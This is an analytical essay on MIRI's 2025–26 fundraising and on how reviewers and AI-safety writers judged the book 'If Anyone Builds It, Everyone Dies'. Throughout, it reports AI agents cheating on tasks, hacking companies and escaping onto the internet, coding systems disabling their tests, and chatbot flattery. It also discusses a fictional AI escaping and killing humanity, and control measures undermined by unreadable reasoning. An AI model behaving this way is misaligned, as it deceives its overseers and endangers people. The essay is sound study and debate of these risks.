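In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from individual donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. The total of $3.4 million was about 57% of the target, but it was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Almost a third of the individual donations arrived on the last day of the year.

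About 350 people gave money, and 195 of them had never given to MIRI before. The new donors gave a little under $700,000, or 38% of the money from individuals. Some may have discovered MIRI through the book, but MIRI doesn't report how many had read it. MIRI's strategy had also changed since 2019, and falling cryptocurrency prices may have reduced gifts from people who had been generous in earlier booms.

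Two donors then gave far more than everyone else combined. An anonymous supporter offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to complete the original target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million soon afterwards. MIRI roughly tripled its reserves, and the campaign was now financially secure for several years, though it owed this more to the two donors than to a wide base of new supporters. MIRI's communications team had already grown from 5 people to 13 by March.

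During an online discussion of the fundraiser, a potential donor asked MIRI for a list of its recent projects and what each had cost. An employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI published some of this information but mainly sought donors who would let it try unusual projects, many of which would fail. The potential donor then asked which projects had been great successes, and how MIRI had known that they achieved their goals and that the goals were worth achieving.

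"The book feels like a slam dunk," the employee replied. They also praised the Agent Foundations team and defended the failed research push of 2020 and 2021 as a good bet at the time. But they didn't say what result would have made the book a failure, which was the important question for a donor comparing MIRI with other charities. By making the bestseller list, the book met a target that MIRI had set in advance. MIRI had set no target for changes in opinion, as in its 2024 strategy.

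MIRI was more cautious in its official assessment. It called the book's reception "a pretty significant splash" and wrote that it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. The promising signs it described were mostly impressions that strangers and friends were more aware of the danger, that journalists mentioned rogue superintelligence more often, and that meetings with policymakers were more productive. These impressions could be accurate, but MIRI's staff had hoped for such changes for more than a year, which may have influenced what they noticed.

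### Public appearances in 2026

MIRI had planned to produce less new material in 2026 and to help others use its existing material. The video team at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, released a film about the book's disaster scenario, and the animation channel Rational Animations adapted ideas from the book's tenth chapter. MIRI also started *AI StopWatch*, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that people who came for the other subjects would become more open to its main argument.

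MIRI also asked supporters to promote a documentary, *The AI Doc*, much as they had promoted the book. The film-makers had interviewed Yudkowsky and another MIRI staff member, but MIRI had no part in making the film. Cinemas sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, according to a count by the film team that MIRI passed on. That is more definite than any audience figure MIRI has given for the book, but it measures interest in a film with many other speakers.

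Soares did most of the public speaking that MIRI reported in the spring. He was one of six speakers in the Isaac Asimov debate, hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. A clip from Soares's book talk at Harvard spread widely on TikTok. He also appeared with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner at a CNBC meeting for company heads, and gave long interviews to two British outlets, the left-wing Novara Media and the conservative Spectator magazine's podcast *Americano*. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, discussed Anthropic's Mythos model on Fox News.

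By autumn, incidents with AI agents and public calls for a slowdown had drawn much more attention to MIRI's subject. MIRI marked this by giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In October, Soares appeared on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic. He repeated his estimate that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and said he had not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for a decade.

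Gioino (2026) reported the conversation for Fortune on 27 October in *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The headline focused on Soares's retirement savings and identified him by a job he had left twelve years earlier. Fortune's page also described him as an "AI kills all humans guy", a phrase he had used in the interview to distinguish his concern from the fear that AI will take people's jobs.

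The article itself quoted Soares as saying that he did not think extinction was inevitable and did everything he could to prevent it. He thought countries should treat a rogue superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and could imagine supporting airstrikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing one. But the article did not mention the treaty that the book had asked governments to sign.

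The choice of headline would not have surprised an early commenter on Soares's May 2025 announcement. The commenter had once told their father that they didn't expect anyone to survive the next couple of decades, but he was far more horrified to learn, on another occasion, that they weren't saving for retirement.

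## What did the press and sceptical reviewers say?

Most reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not accept its central claim. Among 20 who reviewed it in its first year, five broadly accepted the argument, eight found it unproven, four rejected it, and three mainly attacked the writing or the authors. Few said much about the ban, and the draft treaty got almost no discussion.

### How the reviewers divided

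David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and thought anyone who cared about the future should read it. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found its claims credible. He hoped the book was wrong but saw no way to avoid the outcome it described. Kevin Canfield recommended it in the San Francisco Chronicle for its powerful arguments, and Paul Wood wrote in The Spectator that people could still decide to end a "suicide race". The reviewer for the Indian newspaper Business Standard accepted most of the argument and added that superintelligence could arrive within years.

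Other reviewers enjoyed the book or took it seriously without believing its conclusion. Steven Levy wrote in Wired that the scenarios felt too bizarre to be true, but that he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Ian Leslie of The Observer thought it a lot of fun for a book about extinction, but doubted that superintelligence was imminent or that it would probably kill everyone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the book "deeply flawed" in the Times Literary Supplement. He advised his newsletter readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss," in a note titled *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* The reviewer for Arc was unsure whether the authors were right, but thought it unwise to dismiss them. In Spain, El Español's *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026) treated the book as a warning more than a prediction.

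The Spectator published Wood's endorsement of the book and then, within a month, a review by Ball (2025), *The end is nigh*, which dismissed it as a mixture of bad science fiction, weak technical analysis and worse geopolitics. Adam Becker in The Atlantic, Jacob Aron in New Scientist and a reviewer in the libertarian magazine Reason also rejected the book's argument.

In the New York Times, nearly three weeks before the book went on sale, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Grace Byron of the Washington Post thought it read like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored", and Gareth Watkins of the New Statesman said it was not a serious book. Such remarks could put off the general readers MIRI wanted, though they don't bear on whether superintelligence would kill anyone. Some sympathetic readers disliked the writing too. *Book Review*, in the AI policy publication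 Transformer, called the book a needed wake-up call that was a chore to read. The title was another obstacle. In *Book review*, on an environmental blog, Williams (2026) called it hyperbolic and said the book had not been on his reading list.

The table counts the subjects that the 20 reviewers judged. Sixteen wrote for newspapers or established magazines. The other four wrote for smaller publications and add a more technical or foreign perspective. The sample is not random, and it leaves out brief notices in the book trade press and reviews by AI safety writers. The figures are minimums because the count includes only each reviewer's main judgements.

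| Overall verdict | Reviews | Judged the premises | Judged the ban or other remedies | Judged the style, tone or authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly accepts the argument | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Finds it unproven | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Rejects it | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mainly attacks manner or authors | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 6 | 16 |

### "Not evidence"

Becker, a science writer who had already criticised Yudkowsky in a book, called Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but "just wrong", and said they had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* gives the complaint in more detail. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Reason's reviewer objects that this definition assumes the conclusion, because if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent machine must be trying to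 shape the world. Yet an economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without clearing the traffic. In the reviewer's view, language models only predict text, and when companies build agents from them, the parts that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that engineers write and can inspect.

The authors had answered part of this in their online supplement. They argued that accurate prediction can require steering, because a system may need to run experiments to predict the physical world. Reason's reviewer replied that this shows only that a system unable to experiment will predict less well. A weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but still couldn't control the weather.

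That is a good reply, but the authors don't need the definition. They expect AI systems to pursue goals mainly because training rewards persistence on hard tasks. Researchers can test this claim on existing systems, and the events of 2026 support it. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien pointed to agents at OpenAI that had reached the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. These incidents don't fit well with the claims by Reason's reviewer that language models had no ability to act in the world and that the goal-setting parts of agents were understandable because people had designed them.

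The Changing Lanes reviewer changed his mind on this point. In a note added when he reposted his *Book Review*, he described an experiment in which models had to judge a set of work. They judged it positively about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that positive judgements of the same work would lead to "punishment". He concluded that the models were steering by expected consequences, which he called a gesture towards a goal but not yet a goal. His caution is sensible. The experimenters told the models what the consequence would be, so the result doesn't show that the models had a lasting aim of their own.

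Some critics think the word "goal" obscures the question of whether AI systems would really want anything. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes sense only if AI systems come to have real intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to settle whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, telling the reader, "That's between you and your dictionary." This is reasonable for their purpose, since a player loses to Stockfish either way. *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that the question matters for prediction, because a system that truly wants something may behave differently from one that does not. Nobody yet knows how large that difference would be in a superintelligence.

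According to *触媒としての人工知能*, an essay by the Japanese technology writer yomoyomo (2026), Becker had another explanation for why the authors expect AI to seek power. He thinks they attribute a billionaire's desires to a machine. He drew on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who sees Silicon Valley's imagined superintelligence as a reflection of capitalism and its pursuit of monopoly and endless growth. The authors' answer is that resources and survival help with almost any goal. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss explanation of the book, compares this to having to stop for petrol wherever you want to drive. The comparison explains why an AI system would want some resources, but not why it would want so many that nobody else could live. For that, the authors need a further claim about how open-ended its goals would be.

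The complaint about evidence is strongest where it concerns extinction itself. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces a critique by Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the charge in the title, that nothing could prove the case wrong, is worth considering. Soares accepts that today's systems are safe only because an attempt to destroy humanity would fail, so their good behaviour counts for little against his argument, while bad behaviour supports it. The book's claims about training can be tested, as the incidents show, but its claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone can't be, because nobody would survive to record a positive result. The claim could still be true, but support for it has to come from reasoning about weaker systems.

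Soares (2026) wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker version of his view, a chance of extinction of at least 10%, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, a writer at the political news site Talking Points Memo asked where such numbers came from, since people had no way to measure the things they were assigning probabilities to. The writer still thought left-leaning critics were too quick to dismiss the warnings as industry propaganda. The researchers' statements are good evidence that people inside the companies are afraid, but weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

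### "Not near"

Leslie doubted that the kind of superintelligence in the book was imminent. Ball complained that the book describes current systems well and then explains how easily a far more advanced one could kill us, without showing how engineers would get from one to the other or why every safeguard would fail on the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for the catastrophe, but in yomoyomo's summary of their position, not knowing when it will come doesn't mean it is far off. According to Watson, their argument also doesn't require an AI system that suddenly begins to improve itself. Gradual progress would be enough if it continued until AI surpassed people in most fields.

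AI progress since the reviews appeared has weakened the objection. In their anniversary post, the authors recalled that agents had learned to do software tasks that would take a person hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with hacking abilities they compared to a nation state's. A critic who thought in autumn 2025 that AI was about to stall would have been wrong. But in September 2026 Marcus could still write that superintelligence did not exist. He also said, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), that it presumably would exist one day, so he and the authors disagree here about timing.

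The timing of superintelligence matters more to the case for a ban than to MIRI's prediction. If superintelligence is fifty years away rather than five, governments could spend decades on alignment research before they needed to halt anything, and a ban now would sacrifice useful technology for little gain in safety. Uncertainty about the date gives some reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that an immediate ban is better than a later one. MIRI's case for an immediate ban relies on the further argument that governments would find a halt much harder to enforce once someone had trained a dangerous system.

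Several sceptics questioned whether "superintelligence" means anything definite. Dave Karpf, who discussed the book with Becker in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, said that the authors never properly define intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise indefinitely from animals to humans to machines. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

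The blogger Scott Alexander, who shares much of MIRI's concern, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that no elaborate definition is needed. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will surpass people. He added that Pinker had been doubting further progress since 2019, when OpenAI's newest model was GPT-2.

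Alexander's reply answers the problem of definition better than it answers the limits on learning. Reason's reviewer raised those limits too, arguing that markets, societies and ecosystems react to whoever tries to control them, and that no computer, however fast, could predict some of their behaviour. Recent AI progress doesn't settle this. Code runs or fails within seconds, so an AI system can practise programming millions of times, but it would get slower and less reliable feedback if it tried to run an economy or spread a new disease. These limits might make a superintelligence less powerful than Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, though it could be extremely dangerous without controlling everything perfectly.

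### "Parables"

Each chapter of the book begins with a parable, and Ball retold several impatiently. In one, the gods of tigers, redwoods and other species compete for dominion, and none understands why an obscure ape god thinks he has already won. Another spends six pages on alien birds that keep stones in their nests, to show that an intelligent being might have values unlike ours. In a third, the Aztecs wait confidently for the Spanish, unaware that guns exist. Ball noticed that the sceptics in these stories tend to die soon after scoffing at a wiser character.

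The middle of the book tells a story about an invented company, Galvanic, whose AI system, Sable, kills humanity with an artificial cancer. Marcus admired the book as entertainment and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. He thinks people who warn of extinction know little about war. He argues that even if a machine were superintelligent and hostile, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every person, and he has never seen anyone do this well.

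Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the authors present the story as only one example of what might happen, not as a forecast. They use a comparison with Stockfish to explain why they can't name the exact method. They argue in more detail in the online supplement, which even Reason's reviewer found more coherent than the book.

The Stockfish comparison is a reply to the demand for every step of the plan, but it doesn't fully answer Marcus. Stockfish has beaten people in many games with fixed rules and an agreed definition of victory, so they know it will win. Nobody has watched a superintelligence fight humanity. Losing a war also rarely kills everyone on the losing side, so the argument needs a reason why this defeat would be total. The reason given is that a superintelligence would take the resources people need to live, but an analogy with chess can't establish that. The Aztec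 story has a similar limit, because many of the conquered people survived even though the Spanish had weapons they had never seen.

The incidents of 2026 gave Yudkowsky and Soares better examples of how a system can pick up aims its makers never intended, because they can now describe real agents instead of alien birds. They still rely on stories and analogies to argue that misbehaviour by AI systems would lead to everyone's death.

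### "Present harms"

In New Scientist, Aron objected mainly to the book's priorities. He wrote that people alive today matter and that climate change threatens billions of them, but the book hardly mentions it. He compared its reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite loss outweighs any ordinary one. Such reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice if the imagined disaster is large enough.

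Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison, because they don't think the danger is small. In his September 2026 essay, Soares called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. If he is right, the people Aron wants to protect from climate change would die too, so preventing superintelligence would also help them. Aron's charge of neglecting the living therefore depends on the evidence about the size of the risk. It would be fair if the risk were negligible, but is much weaker if the risk is even a few per cent.

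Other critics object to whose problems and views get attention. According to yomoyomo, the researcher Rumman Chowdhury says that many of those who warn of extinction are white men who have never suffered from structural inequality, which makes it easier for them to skip over the harms AI already does. The economist Maximilian Kasy fears that talk of aligning AI with "humanity" obscures a conflict between the people who control the technology and everyone else. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists covering Coxon's resignation treated AI company employees as the natural experts, while ignoring critics such as the linguist Emily Bender or setting them apart as sceptics.

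Some of this criticism describes the press more than MIRI, which does not build frontier AI and wants governments to stop the companies that do. MIRI's news service, *AI StopWatch*, also covers some present harms. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether warnings about extinction reduce concern for present harms, but the reviewers offered no measurements.

Marcus makes a more serious accusation, that the warnings have strengthened the companies they are about. He wrote in September 2026 that venture capitalists invested billions more every time someone shouted that AI would kill us all. He extended the argument to governments in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control, defence secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI. Marcus thinks Hegseth may have been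 so aggressive partly because people had told Washington that the technology would decide the future. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that those who warn of doom expect politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and forget that politicians can be impulsive or act in bad faith.

The early history gives Marcus some support. According to Reason's reviewer, the book says that DeepMind's founders met their first major funder at a MIRI event, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited Yudkowsky with interesting him in general AI. Both contacts came long before the book. It is much harder to show that the 2025 campaign brought in investment, because growing sales and more capable products also attracted investors, and Marcus gives no way to separate these causes. The incidents of 2026 make the choice between present and future harms less sharp, since a company whose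 systems an AI agent has broken into has already been harmed, in a way that the authors treat as an early warning.

### Little attention to the treaty

Only six of the 20 reviewers gave an opinion on the ban or another remedy, and most of them were hostile. Wood supported a halt. Levy thought the proposals were even less likely to happen than software causing human extinction, and Byron complained that the authors' instructions were vague. Aron called the proposals "basically nonsense", citing the limit of eight advanced chips and the willingness to bomb unregistered data centres.

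Reason's reviewer discussed the policy at the greatest length and called it "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer thought a worldwide ban on research into a useful technology, backed by military force, would keep the world permanently prepared for war. Ball thought the plan could itself start a nuclear war, causing the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. He doubted that the great powers would trust one another to keep such an agreement, or that China would quietly accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research.

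Neither reviewer mentions the draft treaty that MIRI published alongside the book. Its exemption for narrow AI would keep some of the useful technology that Reason's reviewer wanted to protect. Its members also promise not to retaliate against a strike that meets the treaty's conditions, which partly answers Ball's complaint, because China would have agreed in advance to tolerate such an American attack if it had joined. But North Korea would have made no such promise unless it had joined too, and China might break its promise once missiles were flying near its border.

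## Where did people who share the worry disagree?

Reviewers who work on AI safety, or write about it regularly, mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but doubted that it almost certainly would. Few wanted an immediate ban. Most are incrementalists, who prefer partial, step-by-step measures. Many belong to the rationality community or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

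Five of these critics cover most of the disagreements. Scott Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems gradually slip out of human control. Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, called the book a "regression" from its authors' earlier writing. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, posted his criticisms on Twitter. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, which refers to the book by its initials. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the book highly and then answered other critics in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

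| Reviewer | View of the danger | Verdict on the book |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% | Recommends it to ordinary readers as an introduction |
| Collier | Thinks there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies | Sends readers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead |
| MacAskill | Puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1–10% | Disappointed by the arguments, but praises the authors' frankness |
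| Shlegeris | Less optimistic than MacAskill | Recommends it to lay readers, but would skip the part on policy |
| Mowshowitz | Expects alignment to be hard, though less hard than the authors do | Recommends it |

### Near-certain, or only possible?

Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument that when a book claims everyone will die if the AI companies succeed, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. Reviewers who already took the danger seriously mainly asked how likely that outcome was.

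Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly differ from the ones its makers wanted, relying heavily on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people now use contraception, join celibate religious orders or devote their lives to physics. Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat happily. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills humans and talks to those instead. In the strangest version, it prefers angry partners, for reasons as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail.

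Alexander thought the authors explained this step remarkably well but wasn't sure it was the step most readers doubt. MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was poor. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog complained that the authors had ignored the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a rebuttal to Bentham's Bulldog but praised him for getting the most important part right.

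MacAskill also distinguished an AI system that fails to do what its user wanted from one that tries to seize power. He saw plenty of evidence of the first and little of the second. As Mowshowitz understood him, he also thought that an AI with the wrong goals might be cautious enough to accept a modest, safe reward instead of gambling on a takeover. Mowshowitz replied that even slightly wrong goals would be catastrophic in a superhuman system, which the whole book had set out to show.

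The book did not persuade Shlegeris of its thesis because it left out counterarguments he considered crucial. Collier objected that it promised to show that every current plan must fail but showed only that every plan might. Several months later, Kraus (2025) wrote in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the thesis was still unproven.

Harms answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the discussion below it, which Collier joined, a commenter, apparently Harms, agreed that the book does not prove extinction would be certain. He hoped it would persuade readers that the danger is extreme, but said he would be surprised if anyone reached Yudkowsky's level of confidence from the book alone. He also declined to defend the book's title as a claim about only today's alignment techniques. He wrote that the quality of the techniques when somebody builds a superintelligence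 is what matters, and that this is harder to predict. Another commenter argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had never claimed a watertight proof, only that the outcome was obvious unless surprising new information turned up.

Zach Robinson, an incrementalist who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, cited a 2022 survey in which AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between about 0.4% and 3%. He also cited a study that found no link between short-term and long-term forecasting accuracy. That finding is an equally good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence and the superforecasters' low figures.

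Alexander considered the opposite mistake, in which a sceptic lists everything that would have to happen before AI became dangerous, assigns each event a probability and a delay, and concludes that the danger is a century away. But he found it hard to choose reasonable numbers that gave less than a 5–10% chance of the worst outcome within ten years.

The near-certainty therefore remains the authors' own judgement, and at least one of their colleagues accepts that the book doesn't establish it. MacAskill's distinction has become less reassuring since he made it, because the hacking by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was much worse than misunderstanding a user. It was still far short of an attempt to take over the world, so it makes the authors' prediction more plausible but not nearly certain.

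### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity will get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Collier thinks this assumes a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI below human ability to AI far above it. If progress is gradual, she argues, engineers can learn from their failures with weaker systems and will have more than one chance. She was astonished that their book gave fast takeoff only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it had already spent years in between.

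Harms replied that the argument doesn't depend on speed. He compared the situation to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers have a great deal of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but everyone still dies if the attempt fails. He likewise thinks research on today's AI is useful but insufficient. Failures with weaker systems give researchers practice on an easier problem. A system too weak to take over might also never think about doing so, because the idea would be of no use to it.

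He added that the authors had written their disaster story to avoid relying on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI keeps rapidly improving itself. Their fictional system, Sable, becomes vastly superintelligent only after it controls the planet. They also write that they could have told a story about thousands of AI systems instead of one.

Collier conceded that her review had overstated their view, but she still thought their case depended on a sudden jump in AI capability. In their story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night, using a new technique, and ends with a workable plan to escape. She also doubted that any fixed level of intelligence would enable a system to take over the world. Biologists had told her that the engineering in such stories would require many slow experiments. She therefore thought AI systems could outperform human experts for a long time without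 being able to defeat humanity, and that what happened in that time would depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

A commenter went further and denied that there would be one decisive system. They compared AI to generations of genetically engineered people, each more capable than the last, who gradually take over the important jobs, so that no one can say which day they took control. Others replied that a gradual takeover would be no safer. People might lose their last chance to stop it long before they noticed, partly because the economy would depend more on AI every year.

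Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't give anyone a second chance after a fatal mistake. Some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody will have tested alignment on one that powerful. But Collier asks how much people will have learned from earlier attempts by then, and the asteroid analogy can't settle that. Calling the lessons "insufficient" is a prediction about future research, and it needs as much support as calling them irrelevant.

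Mowshowitz, who defended the book against Collier on most points, agreed that the time AI spends between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein is a major source of hope. He expected it to last years, not decades, and complained that people were ignoring the warnings they already had. The incidents of 2026 somewhat support Collier's view because they gave developers a chance to study serious misbehaviour in systems too weak to take over, though they don't show whether developers will learn enough from it.

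### Does training on human text help?

AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up human values along with the language. Collier pointed out that the most advanced systems train on text full of human values and ways of thinking, and that when they had acted against people, their motives were hardly alien. Chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps users talking, which makes money for the company. In 2023 Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, told the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife and raged at him like a jealous lover. Developers had since made such hostility very rare, although ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users by September 2025.

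According to Mowshowitz, the writer John Pressman thinks researchers have already solved the problem of getting human values into a machine, but he still expects humanity to fail badly on its present course.

Harms doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives. The chatbot's jealous words don't show that it felt jealousy or wanted Roose's love. He also thought Collier was too impressed by the repairs. Since Sydney, one chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler", others had encouraged users' delusions, and coding systems had quietly disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

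Another MIRI employee, speaking personally in the same discussion, questioned whether researchers understand flattery. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a system trained on those ratings learns to flatter. If this were the full explanation, flattery should increase as developers optimise harder for the ratings. The employee cited a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues that tested this. Only one of three kinds of flattery increased when the researchers selected answers using a model of people's ratings, and two of the three increased during reinforcement learning. Flattery was already common before reinforcement learning began. The explanation may be partly right, but Collier had stated it with more confidence than the evidence allows.

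Training on human text probably makes an AI system more likely to understand what people value, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will act on those values. Human-like motives wouldn't necessarily be safe either, since people also lie, cheat and seek power. The AI agents caught cheating in 2026 did so in familiar human ways, which supports Collier's view that AI motives need not be strange. But that familiarity is little reason to trust such a system with enormous power.

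### Did MIRI's view change when AI changed?

Collier's most distinctive criticism is that MIRI reached its conclusions about one kind of AI and kept them when another kind replaced it. In the blog posts that established MIRI's view, mostly from 2005 to 2008, Yudkowsky pictured AI systems that programmers would write by hand. For years he doubted that neural networks would achieve much, which he later admitted was a mistake. Then deep learning took over, in which engineers train large neural networks on data, and the methods and requirements for progress are completely different. The book discusses these systems at length but reaches the same conclusions.

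Collier illustrated the charge with an example from the second chapter, where the authors argue that engineers grow AI systems instead of designing them and so can't put the right values in by hand. In 2006 Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to end up with the wrong values, even though he assumed that people would design them. By Collier's account, his reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If that argument still holds, she wrote, how people build today's systems shouldn't matter. She concluded that the authors use facts about modern AI when those facts support their thesis and fall back on pure reasoning when the facts don't. She also noted that the five objections they answer in their chapter on why an AI would kill us were all familiar by 2008.

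Harms happily agreed that MIRI's view doesn't depend on any particular way of building an AI system, but he gave reasons for discussing modern systems anyway. He said it shows that the authors know how the technology works, and it begins with products readers have used, such as ChatGPT. It also shows which tools engineers have for aligning an AI system, and how little they understand about what happens inside one.

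He also disputed Collier's history, though from memory. He recalled the old argument as being that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or how to write a procedure that would find them, and said a change of values during self-improvement was never the only concern. He also quoted a recent remark by Yudkowsky that shows one change in Yudkowsky's thinking. Yudkowsky used to warn about near misses, such as an AI that cared about love, happiness and honour but not about music or freedom. He now thinks present methods are too crude to get even that close. A system might appear to want roughly the right things in training, but what it wanted most in the wider world could be very different.

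The reply answers part of the criticism. Reaching the same conclusion about two technologies isn't a mistake if both have the same weakness. Programmers in 2006 didn't know how to write down the right goals, and engineers today don't know how to make sure training produces them. MIRI could reasonably keep its conclusion while changing some of the reasons for it.

It doesn't answer the complaint about selective evidence. If engineers' poor understanding of neural networks is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, then training on human text, gradual progress and the partial success of repairs can also count against it. They discuss more of this in their online supplement, but Collier was reviewing the book. Yudkowsky's poor forecasts about neural networks and about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein are also a reason to be less sure of his other forecasts, although they don't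 show that those are wrong. MIRI's view is still tenable after the change in technology, but Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence in it is hard to justify.

### Could AI help to solve alignment?

Many incrementalists hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Developers would build a system about as capable as a good human researcher, run many copies under close supervision and have them work on aligning a slightly more capable successor. That successor would then help align the next one. Developers would also use control measures, which limit the damage an AI system can do even if it has bad intentions.

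Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the AI companies' existing alignment plans and compare the people behind them to alchemists who promised to turn lead into gold. Shlegeris disagrees because he expects the world to change a great deal before anyone builds superintelligence. Mowshowitz complained that he couldn't find what changes Shlegeris expected. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave a more specific example. He said that if AI stays near the human level for years, people could use agents that are not yet strongly superhuman for alignment research and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system.

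Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that present alignment work was insufficient. MacAskill replied that he still saw no case for certainty that future work would be too, since it might include help from human-level AI, extra time gained through control measures and even deals with misaligned systems.

The plan has two serious difficulties. Researchers would have to check work by systems whose goals they didn't fully trust, and the work would address a problem they hadn't been able to solve themselves. A commenter who defended the book against Collier added that supervision would become harder if AI systems began to reason in an internal notation people couldn't read, as Sable does. People would then know less about a system as it became more dangerous.

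The other difficulty is that AI systems able to do alignment research could probably also make AI more powerful. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, developers will make three to five years of progress in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10–20%. The plan works only if alignment research keeps up, and it is easier to check whether a new system scores higher on a programming test than whether it would remain trustworthy with far more power.

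This is perhaps the most important disagreement between MIRI and the incrementalists, because it determines whether a few more years would help much. Ladish and MacAskill described a reasonable hope, and MIRI's defenders gave good reasons to worry about it, but neither side had strong evidence in these exchanges. The most useful evidence would be an important alignment result that AI systems had largely produced and that people could check for themselves.

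### Does the extinction scenario persuade?

Alexander liked most of the book but thought Sable's story sounded like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. Sable becomes much more intelligent by using a new "parallel scaling" technique, which lets it think with a huge number of chips at once. As far as Alexander knew, nothing like this existed. The invention moves the story from a world where many AI systems slowly improve to one where a single system suddenly becomes dangerous. He wrote that if the authors consider such a jump likely, they should defend it, because it is their main disagreement with moderates, and that otherwise they have tilted the story in their own favour.

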